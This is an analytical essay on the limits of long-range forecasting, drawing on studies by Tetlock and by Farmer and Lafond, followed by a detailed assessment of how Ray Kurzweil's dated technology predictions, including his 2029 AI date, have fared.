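In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, written for the grantmaking foundation Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) looked at how accurate past forecasts made at least ten years ahead had been. He found that very little can be learned from the record. Many of the old forecasts are too vague to score. In 1964, for example, forecasters expected automation to have advanced by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", but it's unclear whether a chess computer would count. Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, and there was usually no simple method to compare them with, so when they were right, one can't tell whether they were skillful or the questions were easy.

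Some of his examples are precise. A forecast from 1980 put the world's population at 6.35 billion in 2000, and one from 1972 put carbon dioxide at 380 parts per million. The true figures were about 6.1 billion and 370. Both forecasts were respectable, but population and carbon dioxide have a lot of momentum, and it is always possible to find a few good forecasts in hindsight. As Muehlhauser complains, most arguments on either side consist of such anecdotes.

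The best evidence comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who began collecting experts' forecasts in the 1980s. He once wrote that there was no evidence that political or economic forecasters "can predict anything ten years out beyond the excruciatingly obvious". In his early data, accuracy fell toward chance at about five years. Muehlhauser checked the numbers and found a smaller fall than people's descriptions had led him to expect.

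Tetlock later ran a forecasting tournament, the Good Judgment Project, with much shorter time horizons. According to a footnote in Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, another copy of Muehlhauser's review, ordinary participants did no better than chance about 375 days before a question closed. The best participants, the "superforecasters", did much better than chance and were about as accurate at 375 days as at 125.

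Even the shape of that decline is hard to interpret. Another commenter in the 2019 discussion points out that many questions asked whether something would happen by a certain date, and such questions get easier as the date approaches. If an earthquake has a 1 in 500 chance of striking on any day, a forecaster a year before the deadline would put the chance of no earthquake at 48 percent. With a month left and no earthquake so far, the forecaster would put it at 94 percent. The forecaster seems much better informed only because there is less time left for an earthquake to strike.

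#### Forecasts scored after 25 years

Tetlock had also asked a few people about the distant future, and the period covered by most of their forecasts ended in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored these forecasts in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024). In 1988, 13 forecasters estimated how likely each of 21 countries or groups was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 forecasters answered the same question for a similar list and estimated the chance of border changes or secession in 40 cases.

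The score for each forecast is (f − x)², where f is the probability the forecaster gave, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. The naive guess in the table below gives every country the same probability, equal to the share of countries that changed in that period. No forecaster could have known that share in advance, so the naive guess is a demanding standard.

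| Years ahead | Nuclear: naive guess | Nuclear: experts | Nuclear: others | Borders: naive guess | Borders: experts | Borders: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 25 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Errors grew the further ahead people forecast, and they grew about two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. Part of the increase arose because more countries change in 25 years than in five, which makes the naive guess worse too. But even at 25 years, the nuclear experts had only half the error of the naive guess. They gave an average probability of 72 percent to the countries that did declare a bomb and 9 percent to those that didn't. For borders, forecasts had a third less error than the naive guess at 5 years but only about an eighth less at 25, and expertise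 didn't help at all.

Accuracy depended more on the subject of the forecast than on how far ahead it reached. Experts forecasting nuclear weapons 25 years ahead scored slightly better than anyone forecasting borders five years ahead, even though changes were about equally common in the two cases. So even within world politics, there is no single limit on how far ahead people can predict.

This is a small study, as Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge. Only four of the forecasters in 1988 were nuclear experts. The events that happened were the nuclear tests by India, Pakistan and North Korea, which counted as five events because two of the countries were on both lists. The researchers chose questions that gave forecasters a fair chance, about things that change rarely but not too rarely, and the period turned out to be fairly calm. In 1997 the nuclear experts thought a nuclear war was less likely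 than the others did. If one had broken out in the following ten years, the experts' average score on that question would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73.

Forecasters also tend to underestimate how risk accumulates over time. If an event has a constant chance f each year, its chance of happening at least once in T years is 1 − (1 − f)^T, so a risk of 1 percent a year becomes 63 percent over a century. Most people who gave a country a chance of 10 percent or more for the first five years did not raise it enough for 10 and 25 years, seemingly because they stayed close to their first number.

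Discussion may not help much when nobody can check the answers for decades. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, had specialists and superforecasters argue for four months about threats to humanity. The specialists began more pessimistic, especially about the long run, and neither side changed the other's mind much.

### Trends in the cost of technology

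Popper was right that trends can stop, but he didn't measure how often they do. Farmer and Lafond did so for production costs in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015). They collected records for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polyester and Japanese beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each past year, they took only the latest six years of data available at the time, extended the average yearly change forward, and compared the result with what happened. This gave them 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

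Their model is a random walk with a trend:

log(next year's cost) = log(this year's cost) + trend + random shock.

In this model shocks are permanent. A technology that has a bad year carries on from its new, higher cost and doesn't tend to return to the old line. If m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend (five in their test), the average squared error h years ahead should be

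(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (h + h²/m)

times the variance of a single year's shock. The term h is there because shocks accumulate. The term h²/m is there because five yearly changes give only a rough estimate of the trend, and the mistake in it counts again every year. By this formula, the typical error at 20 years is about nine times the error at one year.

The actual errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula implies, though the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted at every horizon. Farmer and Lafond got a good match by assuming that part of each year's shock carries over into the next. This lets them measure how uncertain a forecast is. For solar modules, which had become about 10 percent cheaper every year since 1980, they estimated a roughly 5 percent chance that the price would be higher in 2030 than in 2013.

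This partly supports Kurzweil's comparison with a gas. Costs follow their trends well enough for useful forecasts, even though nobody knows which inventions will bring them down. But shocks to costs accumulate instead of averaging out like the random collisions in a gas, so the uncertainty keeps growing.

The test also somewhat overstates the method's accuracy. Farmer and Lafond selected the 53 technologies by looking at their whole records, and a forecaster at the time couldn't have known which costs would keep falling. They had to leave out nuclear power, for example, because it got more expensive. Forecasts more than about eleven years ahead also tended to overestimate progress.

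One can use their formula to estimate how far off a hardware date like Kurzweil's might be. In their data, the cost of a transistor fell by about 39 percent a year. With the full 38-year record, a 20-year forecast of that cost would typically be off by a factor of six, which is less than four years of progress at that pace. The same calculation for solar modules gives a typical error of only a factor of three, but that is more than eleven years of progress because their cost fell more slowly. For transistors 40 years ahead, twice the longest distance that Farmer and Lafond tested, the typical error would be about six years.

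If Kurzweil had claimed only that computing would keep getting cheaper at a steady rate, he could reasonably have dated the result to within about a decade.

### The ordinary claim beside Kurzweil's

| | Long-term prediction is hard | Kurzweil's Singularity |
|---|---|---|
| What it is about | What people can know in advance | How fast technology changes, and how deeply it changes life |
| When it applies | At every date, in 1800 as much as now | In a particular period, around 2045 |
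| Does progress have to accelerate? | No | Yes |
| What happens as time passes | The limit moves forward with the observer | The period gets closer, and then it arrives |
| Does it need predictable trends? | No | Yes, to give a date |

Alessandro Volta announced the first electric battery in 1800. Forty-four years later, Samuel Morse sent a message by electric telegraph from Washington to Baltimore. Nobody who read about the battery in 1800 could have described the telegraph network that grew over the following decades, or its effects on newspapers, railways and war. People living in the 1840s could see how their own decade had turned out, but they couldn't foresee the 1880s.

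An argument that the Singularity must be near because nobody can imagine the world of 2060 would have worked just as well in 1800, when nobody could imagine the world of 1860. Long-term forecasts are likely to fail whether or not progress is about to become extremely fast, so their failure is not evidence that it is.

Kurzweil's test is whether unenhanced people can follow technical progress, not whether they can predict it. Newspaper readers in November 1989 could follow the fall of the Berlin Wall from day to day, though hardly any of them had expected it.

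The poor record of forecasters does bear on one part of Kurzweil's claim, the date. For his date of 2045 to be right, the cost of computing must keep falling for forty years. Farmer and Lafond's evidence supports this, with an error that one can estimate. The fall must also speed up, which their evidence doesn't support. Their model assumes a constant trend, and over longer forecast horizons real progress tended to be slower than that trend, although they note that long-run studies of computers find faster-than-exponential improvement. Finally, cheap computing must transform human life by 2045. No cost record covers this last step, which depends on inventions, laws and what people decide to do with their machines, the kind of thing Popper thought nobody could predict.

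A defender of Kurzweil therefore can't use the unpredictability of the future as an argument for the Singularity and also insist on 2045. The more unpredictable the future is, the less reason there is to believe the date. (Vinge's argument that superhuman minds would be unknowable is a separate matter, because it depends on who makes the decisions rather than on how far away they are.)

### How fast progress could shorten the view

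The two claims are still connected in one way, because faster progress may bring the prediction horizon closer. A calculation with invented numbers illustrates this.

Suppose that people can see ahead only as far as a fixed amount of progress, say 20 years' worth at the rate of 2000. Suppose also that the rate of progress doubles every decade, as Kurzweil estimates. If r is the present rate as a multiple of the rate in 2000, people can see ahead by

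10 × log₂(1 + 1.386/r) years.

The number 1.386 is 20 × ln 2 / 10. The table also gives the result for a rate that doubles only every twenty years.

| Year | Horizon if the rate doubles every 10 years | Horizon if it doubles every 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 105 years | 91 years |
| 2000 | 12.5 years | 15 years |
| 2020 | 4.3 years | 8.6 years |
| 2045 | 10 months | 3.9 years |
| 2100 | 7 days | 7 months |

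With Kurzweil's doubling time, the horizon shrinks from twelve and a half years in 2000 to about ten months in 2045. A company that needed two years to build a factory could not then predict what people would want from it when it opened. The horizon keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, and nothing special happens to it in 2045.

Neither assumption is safe, and the row for 1900 shows that at least one was wrong for the twentieth century. If both were right, an observer in 1900 could have seen 105 years ahead, past nuclear weapons, the transistor and the World Wide Web, but no one did. Either people can't foresee a fixed amount of progress, or the pace of progress didn't double every decade. Kurzweil assumes that it did when he estimates how much progress the century contained.

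It is less plausible that people can foresee a fixed amount of progress than that they can foresee a fixed number of doublings. With a fixed number of doublings, steady doubling keeps the prediction horizon at the same distance, like More's moving horizon. This version also fits the work on cost trends better. In Farmer and Lafond's model, forecast errors multiply the predicted value rather than add to it, so a steady exponential is exactly as hard to forecast twenty years ahead in 2045 as in 2000, however steep the curve has become.

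An increase in the growth rate, by contrast, could make forecasting harder. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also have larger random shocks, roughly in proportion to their speed, and they don't know why. If this also holds when a single technology speeds up, then after its growth rate doubles, we could forecast its cost to within a given factor only a quarter to a half as far ahead. But Farmer and Lafond compared different technologies with one another, so applying their finding to a single technology over time is a guess.

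Many things also change at a pace that doesn't depend on technology. Everyone who will be sixty in 2045 is already alive, and an American president's term lasts four years however fast chips improve. Forecasting can improve too, and if better computers extend how far ahead we can predict as quickly as new inventions reduce it, that distance needn't change.

Even where fast progress shortens the horizon of prediction, we can't infer fast progress from a short horizon. In April 1940, few people in Paris could have predicted who would be governing the city by the end of June, for reasons that had very little to do with the pace of invention.

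## How Kurzweil's dated forecasts have fared

Kurzweil has been writing dated forecasts since the 1980s, and many of the dates have passed. If most had come true on time, technological progress would look about as regular as he thinks it is, and it would be hard to argue that nobody can predict technology decades ahead. Failed forecasts would be evidence against that regularity, but they wouldn't show that progress is slow, since people can misjudge a fast-moving field as easily as a slow one.

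### Kurzweil's grades and other people's

The most carefully checked forecasts come from Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In early 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven forecasts for 2009 that seemed to have failed. Kurzweil replied that the book made 108 forecasts for that year, of which 89 were entirely correct and another 13 were "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years. The science journalist John Rennie describes the exchange in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010). By October, Kurzweil had raised his count to 147 forecasts for 2009 in the same book. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he graded 115 as correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong.

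His comments show how he reached these grades. He had predicted that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewelry. He marks this correct because people carry phones and music players in their pockets, citing a travel jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. He had also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies. He calls this essentially correct, counting the printer on the desk and treating a chip with several processor cores as several computers.

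Rennie objects that such readings leave the forecasts with almost no content. In 2005 Kurzweil told an audience that computers would "disappear" by 2010. If smartphones count as computers that have disappeared, the prediction had already come true when he made it, because some of his listeners probably had a BlackBerry or a Treo with them.

The researcher Stuart Armstrong looked for more detached graders. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he divided the forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details* describes the method. Eighteen people volunteered, and nine sent in a total of 531 ratings, about three per statement. Armstrong allowed Kurzweil until 2011 and gave full credit for trivial forecasts, but he gave vague terms no benefit of the doubt and counted a forecast only if someone who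 believed it in 1999 could have used it to their advantage.

The volunteers rated 42 percent of the statements true or weakly true and 46 percent false or weakly false. One volunteer rated all 172 statements, supplying almost a third of the ratings, but giving each volunteer equal weight hardly changed the result. A separate group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, gave harsher ratings.

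In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with the forecasts for 2019. 34 volunteers made 3,078 ratings of 105 statements, according to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*. They judged more than half of the statements simply false.

| Graders | Forecasts | Right or nearly right | Wrong or nearly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, early 2010 | 108 for 2009 | 94% | 3% |
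| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 for 2009 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 171 for 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's volunteers, 2020 | 105 for 2019 | 24% | 67% |

The rest were partly right or impossible to decide. The drop from 42 to 24 percent is consistent with forecasts getting worse the further ahead they reach, although different people rated different statements in the two years.

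### Why the grades differ so much

Part of the gap comes from how people count forecasts, since different readers have found 108, 147 and 172 forecasts for 2009 in the same book. A commenter on Armstrong's results gave a hypothetical example of four statements, three of which can be true only if the fourth is. If the fourth is false, Kurzweil might count one error and Armstrong four. If six other forecasts were correct, the score would be 86 percent by Kurzweil's count and 60 percent by Armstrong's.

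Splitting a forecast into separate statements can also help Kurzweil. He predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel and local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first statement false and the second true, so half of the forecast counted as right even though roads had hardly changed.

Another commenter suggested that ordinary graders haven't heard of the newest products, while Kurzweil thinks those products are more widespread than they are. For example, Kurzweil insisted that three-dimensional chips were already in common use and named several manufacturers. Rennie found them only in a few niches and cited a market survey's forecast that they would make up about 6 percent of non-memory chips by 2015. One could test the commenter's idea by showing the graders Kurzweil's evidence and asking them to grade again.

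The largest disagreement is about forecasts that come true late. Kurzweil had predicted that a top supercomputer would perform 20 quadrillion operations a second in 2009. IBM planned to start up such a machine in 2012, and the fastest computer of 2010 had about an eighth of that speed. His forecast was therefore three years too early, or about eight times too high, and he prefers to describe the error in years. He argues that his critics had said he was off by decades or centuries, not by a few years.

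He makes the same argument about his best-known forecast. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, with $20,000 at stake. In Kurzweil's film about the Singularity, a computer character fails the test in 2029 and passes it in 2033. Kapor wins the bet in that scenario, but Kurzweil asks whose picture of the future was right.

This is a fair reply to someone who thinks that machines will never pass, but it fits poorly with Kurzweil's reason for making forecasts. He says he began to study trends because most inventions fail by coming out too early or too late. Rennie points out that a company relying on Kurzweil's date for self-driving cars or translating telephones could have been in trouble.

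*Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), an essay marking twenty years since Kurzweil's 2005 book, states that many of the failed forecasts for 2009 had come true by 2020. Armstrong had only suggested this, and his volunteers didn't grade the old list again. The claim is plausible for speech recognition and translation. But most of the forecasts were that some technology would exist or be common, and such a forecast usually stays true once it becomes true. The score can therefore hardly fall over time, so late successes are weak evidence that Kurzweil can predict when things will happen.

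#### Is 42 percent good?

Armstrong thinks that even 30 percent is much better than chance, because many of the forecasts are quite specific. He calls Kurzweil an "acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". But he admits that nobody can calculate what share of such a mixed list would come true by chance.

In *futurist predictions*, the programmer Dan Luu (2022) compared Kurzweil with other forecasters. Luu took names from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid choosing people by their reputation for accuracy. Working from a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions, Luu graded 7 percent as accurate. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3 percent and the futurist Patrick Dixon got 10 percent. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Luu added from memory, got 100 percent, mostly by betting against other people's bold claims. These percentages reflect caution as well as skill, and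 Kurzweil rarely makes cautious predictions.

According to Armstrong's volunteers, Kurzweil's two most accurate forecasts for 2019 were that the human underclass would still be an issue and that privacy would still be a major political issue. Both are forecasts that an existing problem would continue, and neither requires a theory of accelerating progress.

### Computing, and what people do with it

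Kurzweil limits his claim of predictability to the price and capacity of information technology. In his 2010 review, he writes that nobody can predict which company or technical standard will win, or when peace will come to the Middle East. He suggests that his most important forecasts are the ones implied by his graphs.

Kurzweil's graphs got the direction of progress right but overestimated its pace. *Halfway to the Singularity* compares his 2005 projection for 2023 with the data he published later, and finds that $1,000 bought only about a hundredth of the computation he had expected. At one doubling every sixteen months, the average he reports, computing is almost nine years behind his projection. This is a large error for the quantity he knows best, but the computation $1,000 could buy still grew thousands of times over in those eighteen years.

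Forecasts about the effects of computing do well when more computing power leads almost directly to the result. In *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, Kurzweil predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and Deep Blue did it in 1997. Chess programs got steadily stronger as their hardware improved, and the forecast didn't depend on people buying a product or changing their habits.

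Kurzweil's forecasts do worse when they depend on people changing their habits. He expected that by 2019 most meetings would be held remotely. The software was ready in time, but people kept meeting in person until they had to stay home during the pandemic in 2020. He also expected phone calls with three-dimensional images convincing enough to make a caller seem to be in the room, and artificial touch that surrounded the whole body. Armstrong's volunteers marked these forecasts as false.

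Kurzweil has had even more trouble forecasting biology. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would rise by more than a year every year. If a person's remaining life expectancy grew that fast, it would never run out. Luu found that the actual gain was about 0.2 years a year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and that much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date to 2029, which was thirteen years away instead of the ten he had given in 2001.

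A commenter who compared the forecasts for 2009 and 2019 saw a similar pattern, with Kurzweil overestimating changes in hardware and biology but doing much better on software. Carbon nanotubes haven't replaced silicon in computer chips, but live captions and everyday machine translation did arrive, some only just in time for 2019. The commenter doubted that anyone could have predicted them in 1999 by extrapolating from the progress of the translation and speech programs of the time.

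### Four dates from the 2005 book

The 2005 chapter from The Kurzweil Library contains several forecasts that one can check in late 2026.

In 2003 James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, told a conference that in fifty years there would be drugs that let people eat as much as they wanted without gaining weight. Kurzweil answered that it would take five to ten years. He expected the drugs to switch off a gene in fat cells, as researchers had already done in mice. American regulators approved semaglutide for weight loss in 2021. It reduces people's weight by about 15 percent, but it works by imitating a gut hormone that lowers appetite, so they eat less. Neither forecast has literally come true yet, but if semaglutide counts, Kurzweil's latest date was eight years too early and Watson's was more than thirty years too late.

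Kurzweil also wrote that within two decades scientists would understand in detail how every region of the human brain works. Those two decades have passed, and scientists still lack that understanding. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a wiring diagram shows which cells connect but not what the connections do.

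Kurzweil predicted that the 2020s would bring nanotechnology-based devices that could make almost any physical product from cheap raw materials and information. Nobody has built one. Three years of the decade remain, but such a device would need a long series of simpler devices before it, and those don't exist either.

The last forecast is that computers will pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s, and in short conversations they already have. In a 2025 experiment at the University of California, San Diego, people chatted for five minutes with a human and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which was instructed to play a particular character. They picked the machine as the human 73 percent of the time. The bet with Kapor uses a harder test, in which three judges question each candidate for two hours and the computer has to fool at least two of them. Two hours gives a judge time to probe for lapses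 in memory and judgment that never come up in five minutes.

Even the harder test is a poor check on whether machines have reached human-level intelligence, because today's systems can prove famous theorems but are still worse than people at some ordinary work. A machine could fail Kapor's test by showing more knowledge than a person would have, and one that passed might still be unable to run an office.

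### The 2029 date beside other forecasts

Most other people have underestimated AI progress, whereas Kurzweil's forecasts of gadgets were too optimistic. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares predictions with eighteen months of progress. Superforecasters and the public expected much too little. AI experts also expected too little but came closer, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of them, followed in November.

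Todd includes his own mistakes. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94 percent by September. He explains that AI had started to improve faster in 2024, and since he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. This supports Kurzweil's old complaint that even experts expect too little from fast-growing technologies. But most of the cautious forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

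The AI forecasters Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from automating all programming to superintelligence during 2027. Their *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75 percent. At 65 percent, the transition would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029, although they expect slower growth in computing and research staff to delay it. Todd, who considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts, argued in 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, and now thinks he underestimated the pace. Kurzweil's date of 2029, which he has defended since 1999, is therefore close to the dates that some of the better recent forecasters take seriously.

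#### Right for which reason?

If human-level AI does arrive by 2029, how Kurzweil got the date will matter. In 2005 he expected supercomputers powerful enough to emulate human intelligence by 2010 and personal computers that powerful by 2020. On that timetable the hardware is ready years before the software, so his date for a machine passing the Turing test depends on how fast scientists can reverse-engineer the brain. Companies trained neural networks without waiting for that research, and made up for expensive computing by spending far more than the price of a personal computer. OpenAI spent over $100 million to train GPT-4.

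Kurzweil can reply that his trends don't depend on any particular method, since cheap computing makes many approaches possible. He also predicted that neural networks would be in wide use by 2019, which many people would have dismissed in 1999 (he paired them with genetic algorithms, which turned out to matter much less). The success of trained networks supports the general idea that enough computing lets somebody find a way to build AI, but that idea doesn't give a date. To get to 2029, Kurzweil also had to estimate how long the software would take, and he based that estimate on a method that didn't work.

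A lucky forecast can also look skillful if people single it out afterward. Suppose a hundred people each pick a year for human-level AI at random between 2000 and 2099. About five will be within two years of the right answer, whatever it is, and people will remember those five. Fewer remember failed forecasts, such as the AI pioneer Herbert Simon's 1965 prediction that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

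Kurzweil differs somewhat from those five because he was a famous forecaster of AI long before anyone could tell whether he was right, kept the same date for decades, and bet money on it. A success in 2029 would be good evidence that he understood something about AI that most experts missed. It would be much weaker evidence for 2045, because that date now depends on his molecule-sized robots working inside the human body, and his forecasts have done worst on new hardware and on the body.
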